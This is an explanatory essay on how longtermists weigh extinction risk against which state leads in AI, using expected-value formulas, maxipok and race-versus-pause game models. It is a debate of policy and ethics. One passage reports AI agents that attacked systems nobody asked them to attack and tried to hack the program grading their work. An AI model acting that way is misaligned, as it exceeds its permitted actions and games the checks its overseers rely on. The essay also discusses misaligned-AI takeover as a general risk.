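# Extinction risk and the values of the state that leads in AI: how longtermists weigh them

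## The question and the ideas behind it

States that build advanced AI must weigh two dangers. A rival might be first to build AI powerful enough to let it rule everyone else, perhaps permanently. Or the AI might escape human control and kill everyone, whichever state built it. A state that speeds up reduces the chance that its rival leads, but probably raises the chance of extinction. Slowing down to make its AI safer has the opposite effects. The usual example is the United States and China, though any liberal state with an authoritarian rival would face the same choice.

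Patriotism leads Americans and Chinese to opposite answers. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) For anyone whose morality covers the whole world, the moral claim holds only if that nation's victory would be much better for the world.

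The interests of people alive today don't settle the matter either. They give a strong reason for haste, since powerful AI might cure diseases that are killing people now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. After any long delay, many families would have a similar story. But anyone who counts future people also has to consider that a delay would lose some years of benefits, while extinction or permanent tyranny would lose everything that might have come afterwards.

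### The basic ideas

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, because most people who could ever live have not been born yet. Suppose a government can bury its nuclear waste in cheap canisters that will leak in 5,000 years or in more expensive ones that won't. Longtermists think the leak matters a great deal, even though it would harm nobody alive today.

Longtermists usually start from an impartial view, which gives equal weight to everyone's interests, whatever their nation and whenever they live. A child with malaria in Lagos counts the same as one in Los Angeles or one in the year 3026. Someone can hold this view and still favor one government over another. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that Amodei treats countries as competitors instead of as parts of one "human family". That objection is fair against a patriot's argument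 for racing, but weaker against someone who wants one side to win because people everywhere, including those on the losing side, would be better off.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Amodei describes the 2026 OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a swarm with the same faults and much greater abilities.

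An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. The obvious kind is extinction, such as from a virus that kills every human being. A world government that tortures dissidents and can never fall might be another kind, even with ten billion people living under it. Both dangers in the choice could be existential catastrophes, so the term doesn't tell us which is worse. In the calculations, "extinction risk" also covers an AI takeover that leaves a future of no value, even if a few humans survive.

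The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for complete world domination. A state whose drones and hackers could disable every rival's nuclear weapons overnight would have such a lead. Value lock-in is a further step, after which the values of those in power can hardly change. A dictator with a police force of perfectly obedient machines might reach it. A large advantage can exist without lock-in. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world, and it then lost its monopoly.

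Racing means developing AI with the main aim of building it before a rival does. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. Restraint means accepting slower development for the sake of safety, alone or by agreement. For example, a company might hold back a finished model for six months of further tests. A government can also combine the two, by slowing its own companies while still refusing to sell chips to its rival.

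### The case for leading

The case for leading in AI took its present form in two essays from 2024. One is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It uses the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over an Iraqi army at least as large. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as great an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq, even against a state with nuclear weapons. A dictator with that lead could also use it at home to put an end to coups and revolts.

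Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because nobody knows what the right values are, and free societies have ways of finding and correcting their mistakes. An impartial person can share this reason. If the winner's values may last for a very long time, the ability to revise them matters a lot.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei saw no strong reason to believe that AI would favour democracy by itself, and thought it might well favour propaganda and surveillance. The essay therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, use AI for military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. The permanence is what matters to a longtermist,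 because a decade of American dominance would matter little over a future of many thousands of years.

Both essays address the risk of losing control. Aschenbrenner thinks democracies need a lead to have time for safety. A two-year lead would let them pause for six months at a critical moment, which a two-month lead would not allow. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

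Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Two governments that cared equally about everyone and agreed on the facts would not face this dilemma, since they would rank the outcomes alike. Actual governments rank them differently, so even an impartial adviser has to ask what the other side will do.

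### How the race became the common story

American talk of an AI race is older than these essays. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, urged the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT appeared that November, officials took up the stronger idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance.

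Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says the essays of Aschenbrenner and Amodei did the most to spread this version. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to announce that "America Must Win the AI War".

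People have meant different things by winning. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined it as a world that runs on American technology, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Winning in this sense means gaining market share, which does not determine the far future. Krishnan's remark now looks less plausible. By September 2026 Amodei was describing AI that increasingly builds its own successors, and the White House has since signed an accord on superintelligence.

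Transformer also points to financial interests. Defence firms won contracts, AI companies used China as an argument against regulation, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These interests are a good reason to check the claims, but they don't show that the claims are false, since some people would be expected to invest in what they believe. Transformer's objection about China itself seems stronger: the country's main AI plan is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that treating AI as a matter of national security helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes.

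### The case for putting survival first

People who put survival first doubt that winning an AI race would benefit the winner. The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is flawed whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race". An ordinary arms race leaves one side ahead, but Tegmark argues that whoever finishes this one first brings disaster on both. The entente would almost guarantee that China raced too, and both sides would cut corners on safety. An AI that nobody controls would not serve either government, so it would matter little which country built it.

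That conclusion holds only if losing control is highly likely. If a hurried project had, say, a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, there would still be a winner nine times out of ten, and the winner's values would matter. Calling it a "suicide race" would then be misleading, though the name would be fair if the chance of disaster were 90 percent. Even 10 percent would be an appalling risk to take with everyone's life.

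Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't need such a high figure. They grant for the sake of argument that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, then list several catastrophes that racing could make more likely, including takeover by misaligned AI, a preventive war to stop the leading state, and the misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it. These risks rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one still has to deal with the others. But their threshold for a catastrophe is 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, which is far short of extinction, so a longtermist can't simply include the whole list in an estimate of extinction risk.

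Mateusz separates the steps in the case for leading. One can believe that AI could give a state a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, and even that the country could get it fairly soon, and still deny that racing is the best option once rivals react. A race can leave both sides worse off than before, even if one gains power over the other.

Both camps see danger in a close race. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. Aschenbrenner shares this fear. Both propose to widen the gap by denying China chips and guarding American secrets. Their critics expect this to make China race harder or do something worse. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that an overwhelming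 American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a factual question, how China would respond.

### How far Amodei has moved

Amodei's public stance had changed noticeably by late 2026, mostly on speed. Earlier that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei already wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release, but did not ask companies to develop them more slowly. In the essay's last part, Amodei urged democracies to secure the lead and compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, citing AI's growing part in AI research and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei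 (2026) outlined laws for slowing down but still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

According to Bauschard, the September essay would have democracies slow down only by as much as they lead the Chinese projects. They would use that lead to work on safety, which is close to what Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape control while assuming that it would obey China. The passage Bauschard quotes is more careful than that. It says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". It does assume that American companies are preventing those risks, which people who put survival first dispute.

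Others objected to the plan for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought it gave away too much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

### What the answer depends on

An impartial longtermist choosing between racing and restraint has to compare their expected values, which means multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. This requires several estimates, on which people who share every moral premise can differ widely.

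- What humanity loses if it dies out, counting the people who would otherwise have lived.
- How likely it is that a lead in AI becomes a decisive strategic advantage, and that the winner's values then lock in. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country could keep a large enough lead for long.
- How good the authoritarian-led future would be compared with the liberal-led one, meaning the futures that follow if one or the other kind of state leads and humanity survives. The value ratio, r, is the expected value of the authoritarian-led future divided by that of the liberal-led one, with extinction set at zero. At r = 0.9 the wrong winner costs a tenth of the future's value. If r is negative, extinction would be better than the wrong winner.
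- How much racing improves the liberal side's chance of leading, given that the rival will react.
- How much racing adds to the risk of extinction, and whether that exceeds the break-even risk, the level at which racing and restraint have equal expected value.

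## How much extra extinction risk a better winner could justify

These estimates fit into one short formula. With extinction at 0 and the liberal-led future at 1, the authoritarian-led future is worth r. Let S be the chance that humanity survives, and let q be the chance, given survival, that the liberal state leads. A policy then has an expected value of

S × [r + q(1 − r)]

The bracket is the average value of the future if humanity survives. That future is worth r if the worse state wins, and a liberal lead, which has probability q, adds the remaining 1 − r. If r is 0.8 and the two states are equally likely to win, the bracket equals 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, halfway between the values of the two futures.

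S covers extinction risk from every source, whoever builds the AI. If the liberal state's companies were more careful than their rivals, its lead would raise S too.

Racing is meant to raise q, but it probably lowers S. It has the higher expected value only if the rise in q makes the bracket grow by a larger factor than S shrinks.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose restraint gives humanity a 95 percent chance of survival and the two states equal chances of leading, while racing raises the liberal state's chance of leading to 80 percent. How much extinction risk could racing bring before it stopped being worthwhile?

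If r = 0.8, restraint is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and racing is worth S × (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.96S. The two are equal when S = 0.855 / 0.96 = 0.891, so the break-even extinction risk is about 11 percent. Restraint already carries a 5 percent risk, so the better odds could justify about six extra percentage points. The same calculation gives very different answers for two lower values of r.

| r | Value of restraint | Value of racing | Break-even S | Break-even risk |
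|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | S × 0.96 | 0.891 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.523 | S × 0.82 | 0.637 | 36% |
| −0.5 | 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.238 | S × 0.70 | 0.339 | 66% |

The negative r in the bottom row is a much stronger claim than that the authoritarian-led future would be bad.

The break-even risk also depends heavily on how much racing improves the odds. If racing raised q only from 0.5 to 0.55, the break-even risks would fall to 6, 12 and 27 percent. An American who thinks China's victory would be terrible should therefore accept little extra risk if they also think a crash programme would barely change who wins.

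For small changes, the formula shows how much q must rise to make up for a lower chance of survival. Starting from restraint, a one-point drop in the chance of survival requires a rise of almost five percentage points in q if r is 0.8, but only about two thirds of a point if r is 0.1. When r is about 0.31, a one-point rise in q is enough.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who found defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Under the formula, an impartial person could also take that gamble at r = 0.1 with a 30-point gain in q. But even someone who thinks the wrong winner would be as bad as extinction (r = 0) should refuse to race in this example once the risk exceeds 41 percent, because restraint still offers an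 even chance of the good outcome.

### Why extinction does not automatically dominate

Longtermists often argue that extinction matters more than anything else because it would prevent an astronomical number of lives. That is a good reason to put extinction ahead of ordinary concerns, such as next year's economic growth, but not ahead of a danger that would last as long as the future does.

Suppose the liberal-led future would contain 1,000 trillion good lives. Extinction would lose all of them, and if r is 0.8, an authoritarian victory would lose the equivalent of 200 trillion. Only the ratio of these losses affects the choice. If the future were a thousand times larger, both losses would grow a thousandfold and the break-even risk would stay at 11 percent. If an authoritarian state would also allow fewer people to exist, perhaps by never settling space, r should be lower to account for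 that.

The same cancellation applies to the opposing argument that we must prevent permanent tyranny whatever the risk, because it would last for millions of years. Extinction would last at least as long. How much extra extinction risk a better winner could justify depends heavily on whether the wrong winner would lose a tenth of the future's value or nine tenths, and the size of the future doesn't settle which.

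### Surviving and Flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Phil Trammell use a similar model in *Supplement* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They approximate the value of the future as Surviving multiplied by Flourishing (S × F).

Surviving is the probability of getting through this century without an event that almost guarantees a future of near-zero value, meaning within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the "best feasible future", which is the future at the 99.99th percentile of how well someone thinks things could go.

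Here, unlike in the earlier formula, the value 1 stands for the best feasible future rather than the liberal-led one, and a dictatorship that destroyed nearly all value would count as a failure to survive.

A future can score low on Flourishing without being miserable. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* gives the example of Cockaigne, an imagined medieval land with endless food and no old age. Medieval peasants might have thought today's rich countries were Cockaigne, but these countries are far from perfect. A future that looks like utopia to us could fall just as far short of what was possible.

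For illustration, MacAskill and Trammell put Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent, which makes the future worth 8 percent of the best feasible one. Removing the 20 percent extinction risk would raise that to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. By this measure, poor futures are 36 times as large a problem as extinction. In *Better Futures*, the series that the essay supplements, MacAskill (2025) adds that raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the extinction risk.

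Other inputs give very different ratios. The ratio is only 1.9 with Surviving at 65 percent and Flourishing at 50 percent, but 9,801 with Surviving at 99 percent and Flourishing at 1 percent. MacAskill and Trammell settle on about 100. Flourishing is the larger problem whenever its percentage is lower than Surviving's. If Flourishing is at 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 90 percent for Surviving to be the larger problem.

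Some longtermists also ask which worlds we would be saving. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. Most preventable catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so someone who has just prevented one should be 95 percent sure they live in that world. They should expect Flourishing of 1.9 percent instead of the average of 10 percent. On these numbers, preventing extinction is worth about a fifth of what the average would suggest. This result depends on dangerous worlds also being badly governed in other ways, which seems reasonable but could be wrong.

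Besides scale, MacAskill and Trammell consider neglectedness, or how little work a problem receives, and tractability, or how much good more work would do. People already want to avoid dying. At the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people feel as strongly about whether someone thousands of years from now makes a subtle moral mistake. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving.

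They also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but good rules for dividing up space would probably need international agreement. These two guesses roughly cancel, so Flourishing's greater scale would seem to put it far ahead. But they claim only that it is at least a comparable priority, because they are least sure about tractability. Given how rough the guesses are, this modest conclusion is the right one.

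A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* rejects the split between Surviving and Flourishing, arguing that solving alignment would probably also bring a near-best future and that failing would kill everyone. If so, Flourishing is already close to its ceiling, and Surviving should get nearly all the attention.

### Room to improve is not a reason to race

The 72 points are the distance to the best feasible future, and a liberal victory might cover very little of it. So even if Flourishing matters as much as Surviving, that alone doesn't justify a state in accepting more extinction risk to make sure the right side wins.

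Suppose Flourishing is 10 percent and each state has an even chance of leading. If r is 0.8, the liberal-led future is worth 11.1 percent of the best feasible one and the authoritarian-led future 8.9 percent, which average to 10. Guaranteeing a liberal lead would raise Flourishing by 1.1 of the 90 missing percentage points. If r is 0.1, the two futures are worth 18.2 and 1.8 percent, and the guarantee would add 8.2 points.

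Removing a 20 percent extinction risk is worth as much as adding 2.5 points to Flourishing. So the guaranteed liberal lead would do less good than removing the risk in the first case, and more in the second. They would do equal good at r = 0.6. Someone can agree with everything MacAskill and Trammell say about scale and still think r is above or below 0.6.

Racing also isn't a neglected cause. In a footnote, MacAskill and Trammell say that many people already want to stop an authoritarian country from winning the race to AGI, so work toward that goal is probably worth less than other ways to improve the future. A philanthropist with a million dollars might do more good by funding research on how to stop a general from using AI to stage a coup than by funding another report on how to beat China.

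Some proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, do resemble racing. Democracies could speed up their AI by removing unnecessary regulation, or slow down autocracies with export controls and better protection against theft. But MacAskill warns that many of these measures could feed an arms race. He also wants to stop any single country from dominating the world, because even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour.

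### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes S and q as given, but both depend on what the rival does. If the United States sped up and China responded in kind, q might return to 0.5 while the added risk remained. Racing would then be worse at every r above −1. (Below that, with even odds, survival itself would have negative expected value.)

Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if it thought America was. As evidence to the contrary, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) mention in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

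In Roussel and colleagues' game, both states choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −C. If C is zero and both states are equally careful, this is the formula above with r = 1 − W. A state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses has none.

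For two evenly matched states with fairly good information, the results depend on what the other side does:

- If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Measured with catastrophe at zero, pausing is still the better choice if r is above about 0.61.
- If the rival races, pausing cuts the state's own chance of winning to 18 percent and the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, since the reckless side usually wins. Pausing is then better only if r is above about 0.90.

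Between those two values, each state should do whatever the other does, whether that is pausing or racing. An agreement that both sides could check might therefore do a lot of good, even if neither state cares about the other's welfare. The model assumes that each state decides only once, but in reality each could watch the other and change course.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result for a race that is already under way. A catastrophe harms both sides, whoever causes it. If the rival is going to deploy its AI anyway, with the same chance of disaster, holding back protects nobody and gives away the lead, so the size of the harm does not affect the decision. In the formula, S is the same under both policies, so racing is the better choice whenever r is below 1. This follows from Tan's assumptions, but it is a poor guide when the rival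 can still be persuaded to wait. It also leaves out the chance that a careful state wins despite its caution, which is why pausing still reduces the risk a little in the game of Roussel and colleagues.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what a state should do if its rival has already agreed not to build superintelligence. It sets the value of a mutual pause at zero. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, then building alone is worse than pausing once the risk of extinction exceeds 10 percent. How bad losing would be doesn't matter, because the rival isn't competing. For a longtermist, the difficult part is choosing the ratio of nine. If a pause only postpones a wonderful future, waiting loses almost nothing and the threshold is close to zero. If the pause would last forever and keep humanity on Earth, winning might be worth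 far more than the pause, and the threshold could be well over 50 percent.

The formula also assumes that one of two states wins completely, but a leading state might have to share power with its rival. MacAskill argues that a country would much prefer 80 percent of very large resources to an 80 percent chance of getting all of them. That preference makes sense for a government that wants to survive. But if value grows in proportion to resources, an impartial person should be indifferent between liberal values shaping 80 percent of the world and an 80 percent chance that they shape all of it. Such a person would want the shared outcome mainly because it made a dangerous race less likely.

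*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a model that treats conquest by a rival as no better than nuclear war or an AI takeover, which means r = 0. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Raising r to correct this could make racing more tempting, whereas in the worked example a higher r makes it less tempting. The example differs because restraint there still leaves a 50 percent chance of an authoritarian lead, so a higher r improves the expected outcome of restraint too. If restraint instead means an agreement under which nobody gets conquered, a higher r improves only the expected outcome of racing.

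Some policies might raise both S and q. MacAskill suggests that the United States could extend its lead through investment, security, export controls and the recruitment of Chinese researchers, then slow down when AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Aschenbrenner has a similar idea of using part of a lead to work on safety. Any policy that kept survival at 95 percent and raised q to 0.7 would beat the restraint in the example at every r below 1.

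Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a plan would work. It depends on China letting America reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and on Washington using its lead for safety, in which the Trump administration had shown little interest. America would also have to stop accelerating when its advantage was growing fastest.

A less ambitious option is to make AI safer while barely slowing its development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect who wins so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Suppose they lowered q from 0.80 to 0.79. Even with r = 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of survival, the rules would be worth having if they reduced extinction risk by one percentage point.

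## What extinction costs on an impartial view

The case for putting survival first usually starts with a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984. He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Today the 99 percent war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill about 80 million more. Most people therefore think the biggest difference is between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because 80 million survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so less than 0.002 percent of civilisation's possible history has passed.

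Bostrom estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) more people could live. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If future people settle space and live as software, Bostrom's lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives.

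Such numbers cancel out when we compare extinction with the wrong winner, but they do tell us how much a delay would cost.

### Why waiting looks cheap

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) opens with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose over ten trillion potential lives. Speeding up technology would then seem to matter more to a utilitarian than almost anything else.

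Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. If the usable resources run down evenly over a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 percent of them, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. A ten-year pause would waste a hundred-millionth of them, so it would be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

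Longtermists who accept this have almost no reason to hurry to reach the stars, but they may have other reasons to hurry, because pandemics and nuclear weapons would still threaten humanity during a pause. Suppose advanced AI would carry a 10 percent extinction risk if we launched it today, safety research cuts that risk by a fifth each year, and other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Waiting is worthwhile for about 14 years, after which another year of research would remove less risk than the other dangers would add. If research made no progress, waiting would only add to the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

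The astronomical waste argument also leaves out the rival state, so it supports a mutual pause much more strongly than a unilateral one.

### Maxipok and the futures in between

Bostrom suggests that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb "maxipok".

In a contest between two states, maxipok effectively rounds r, the value ratio, to 1 or 0. If an authoritarian-led future would not be an existential catastrophe, it counts as OK under maxipok, just like the liberal-led one, so r rounds to 1 and the right policy is whichever gives the best chance of survival. If it would be an existential catastrophe, it counts as no better than extinction, and r rounds to 0.

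In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi show what this rounding can cost. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. When a policy changes both, the gain in expected value is

(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

The first term is the policy's "existential impact" and the second its "trajectory impact". Maxipok considers only the first.

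Their example is a world government that would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but also lock in authoritarian controls that made future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. Its existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05. Under Maxipok, we should choose this government even though it makes the future worse by 0.04.

Racing can create the same conflict in reverse. Suppose it cuts the chance of survival from 95 to 90 percent and raises the liberal state's chance of leading from 50 to 80 percent. If r is 0.8, the added extinction risk lowers expected value by 0.045 and the better odds raise it by 0.054. Racing is very slightly better, so someone who followed maxipok and refused to race would lose little. If r is 0.1, racing is better by about 0.22. Maxipok then gives the right answer only if a future worth a tenth of the liberal-led one counts as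 a catastrophe.

The rule would work well if hardly any plausible futures were between nearly worthless and nearly the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested that it might hold because sufficiently good civilisations might all drift toward the best possible trajectory. The argument is that people soon have enough luxuries but can always do more good, so the immensely rich people of the future would spend most of their wealth on moral aims. MacAskill and Assadi reply that those aims could be mistaken. For example, rich believers might fill the galaxy with temples to their god. An immortal dictator might also learn what was good and not care, or refuse to listen to any argument that could change their mind.

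Perhaps instead there is a low ceiling on how good a future can be. If 100 billion people were free, safe and wonderfully happy, few of us would accept a 99.9 percent risk of extinction for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. If almost any decent future is close to the ceiling, survival is most of what matters. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. The value of futures could then vary widely below zero, and Dichotomy would fail there.

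A third possibility is that the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so a civilisation that fails to find it achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that different groups might divide up space, in which case the value of the future would depend on how much space went to the groups that found the best use.

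Even if true, that third possibility supports putting survival first only if survivors will do about equally well whoever leads. Suppose only a near-perfect future counts for anything, and that a liberal-led world has a 20 percent chance of reaching one while an authoritarian-led world has a 5 percent chance. Every outcome is then all or nothing, but r is 0.25, and maxipok implies that it matters a great deal who leads.

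### The debate over weaker versions

On the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Cotton-Barratt objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with the alternatives. Bostrom did call it only a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt also thought that MacAskill and Assadi had shown that better actions might exist but hadn't given people a better way to find them.

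Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. On this version, most things that could lock in and keep us from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as those outcomes, and would therefore be existential catastrophes. A universe split evenly between a civilisation that used its half well and one that didn't would be an exception.

This version makes maxipok defensible again, but it gives less support to focusing on survival alone. If an authoritarian victory led to a lock-in of this kind, it would be nearly as bad as extinction, and under the rule we should try to prevent both.

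Another commenter gave a practical reason to keep the rule. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on whose values should last. Sharing a goal is a real advantage when each is watching what the others do.

A third commenter argued that if vast numbers of groups divided up space, their differences would average out. The average would be hard to change, so surviving until then would matter most. This seems right if there are a million independent societies, but not if a single state has already beaten everyone else.

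Maxipok has a bigger problem if a lasting mediocre future is likely, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect. Suppose humanity survives for a billion years and everyone is content, but the future achieves only 10 percent of its potential value. By the usual definition, this is an existential catastrophe. If most futures in which humanity survives are like this, they would not count as OK, and maxipok would no longer mean putting survival first.

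If we called that future OK because its people are happy, maxipok would give us no reason to prefer achieving 20 percent of the potential to achieving 10 percent. That doubling would do far more good than removing all extinction risk this century. Forethought reports this risk as 1 percent according to superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and about 4 percent according to the forecasting site Metaculus. The doubling would also do more good than removing the 16 percent total existential risk that the philosopher Toby Ord estimates.

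### Whether survivors could correct a bad start

People who put survival first can reply that a mediocre or oppressive beginning need not last, whereas extinction is permanent. Spain, for example, became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death. Bostrom argues more generally that because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer toward it. Economists call the benefit of keeping choices open "option value".

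The argument gets weaker as lock-in gets more likely. Suppose an authoritarian-led future would be worth 0.1 if it never improved, and as much as the liberal-led future if survivors corrected it. If L is the probability that the bad start becomes permanent,

r = (1 − L) × 1 + L × 0.1

As the chance of lock-in increases from 20 percent to 90 percent, r falls from 0.82 to 0.19. In the worked example of racing and restraint, that increase raises the break-even risk from about 10 percent to about 33 percent. Two people with identical values could disagree this much just because one of them thinks dictatorships always fall eventually.

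Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, partly because AI systems might enforce a constitution indefinitely. A short dictatorship could also become a long one. A ruler who is secure for ten years might use that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, during which advanced AI might arrive.

Option value depends on what the survivors want as well as what they can do. Bostrom's hope requires that our values not become corrupted as we gain power. People who grew up with a ruler's propaganda might be free to change course but see no reason to do so.

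A liberal victory could also lock in mistakes, such as denying rights to artificial minds that can suffer. The option-value argument therefore supports a pause in which neither side wins yet, provided that the pause can end, since Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

### How the answer changes with the moral theory

The argument so far has assumed something like a total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On this view, it is a loss if a happy person never exists. Many people reject this implication, since we feel sorry for a child who dies but not for the children a couple decided not to have.

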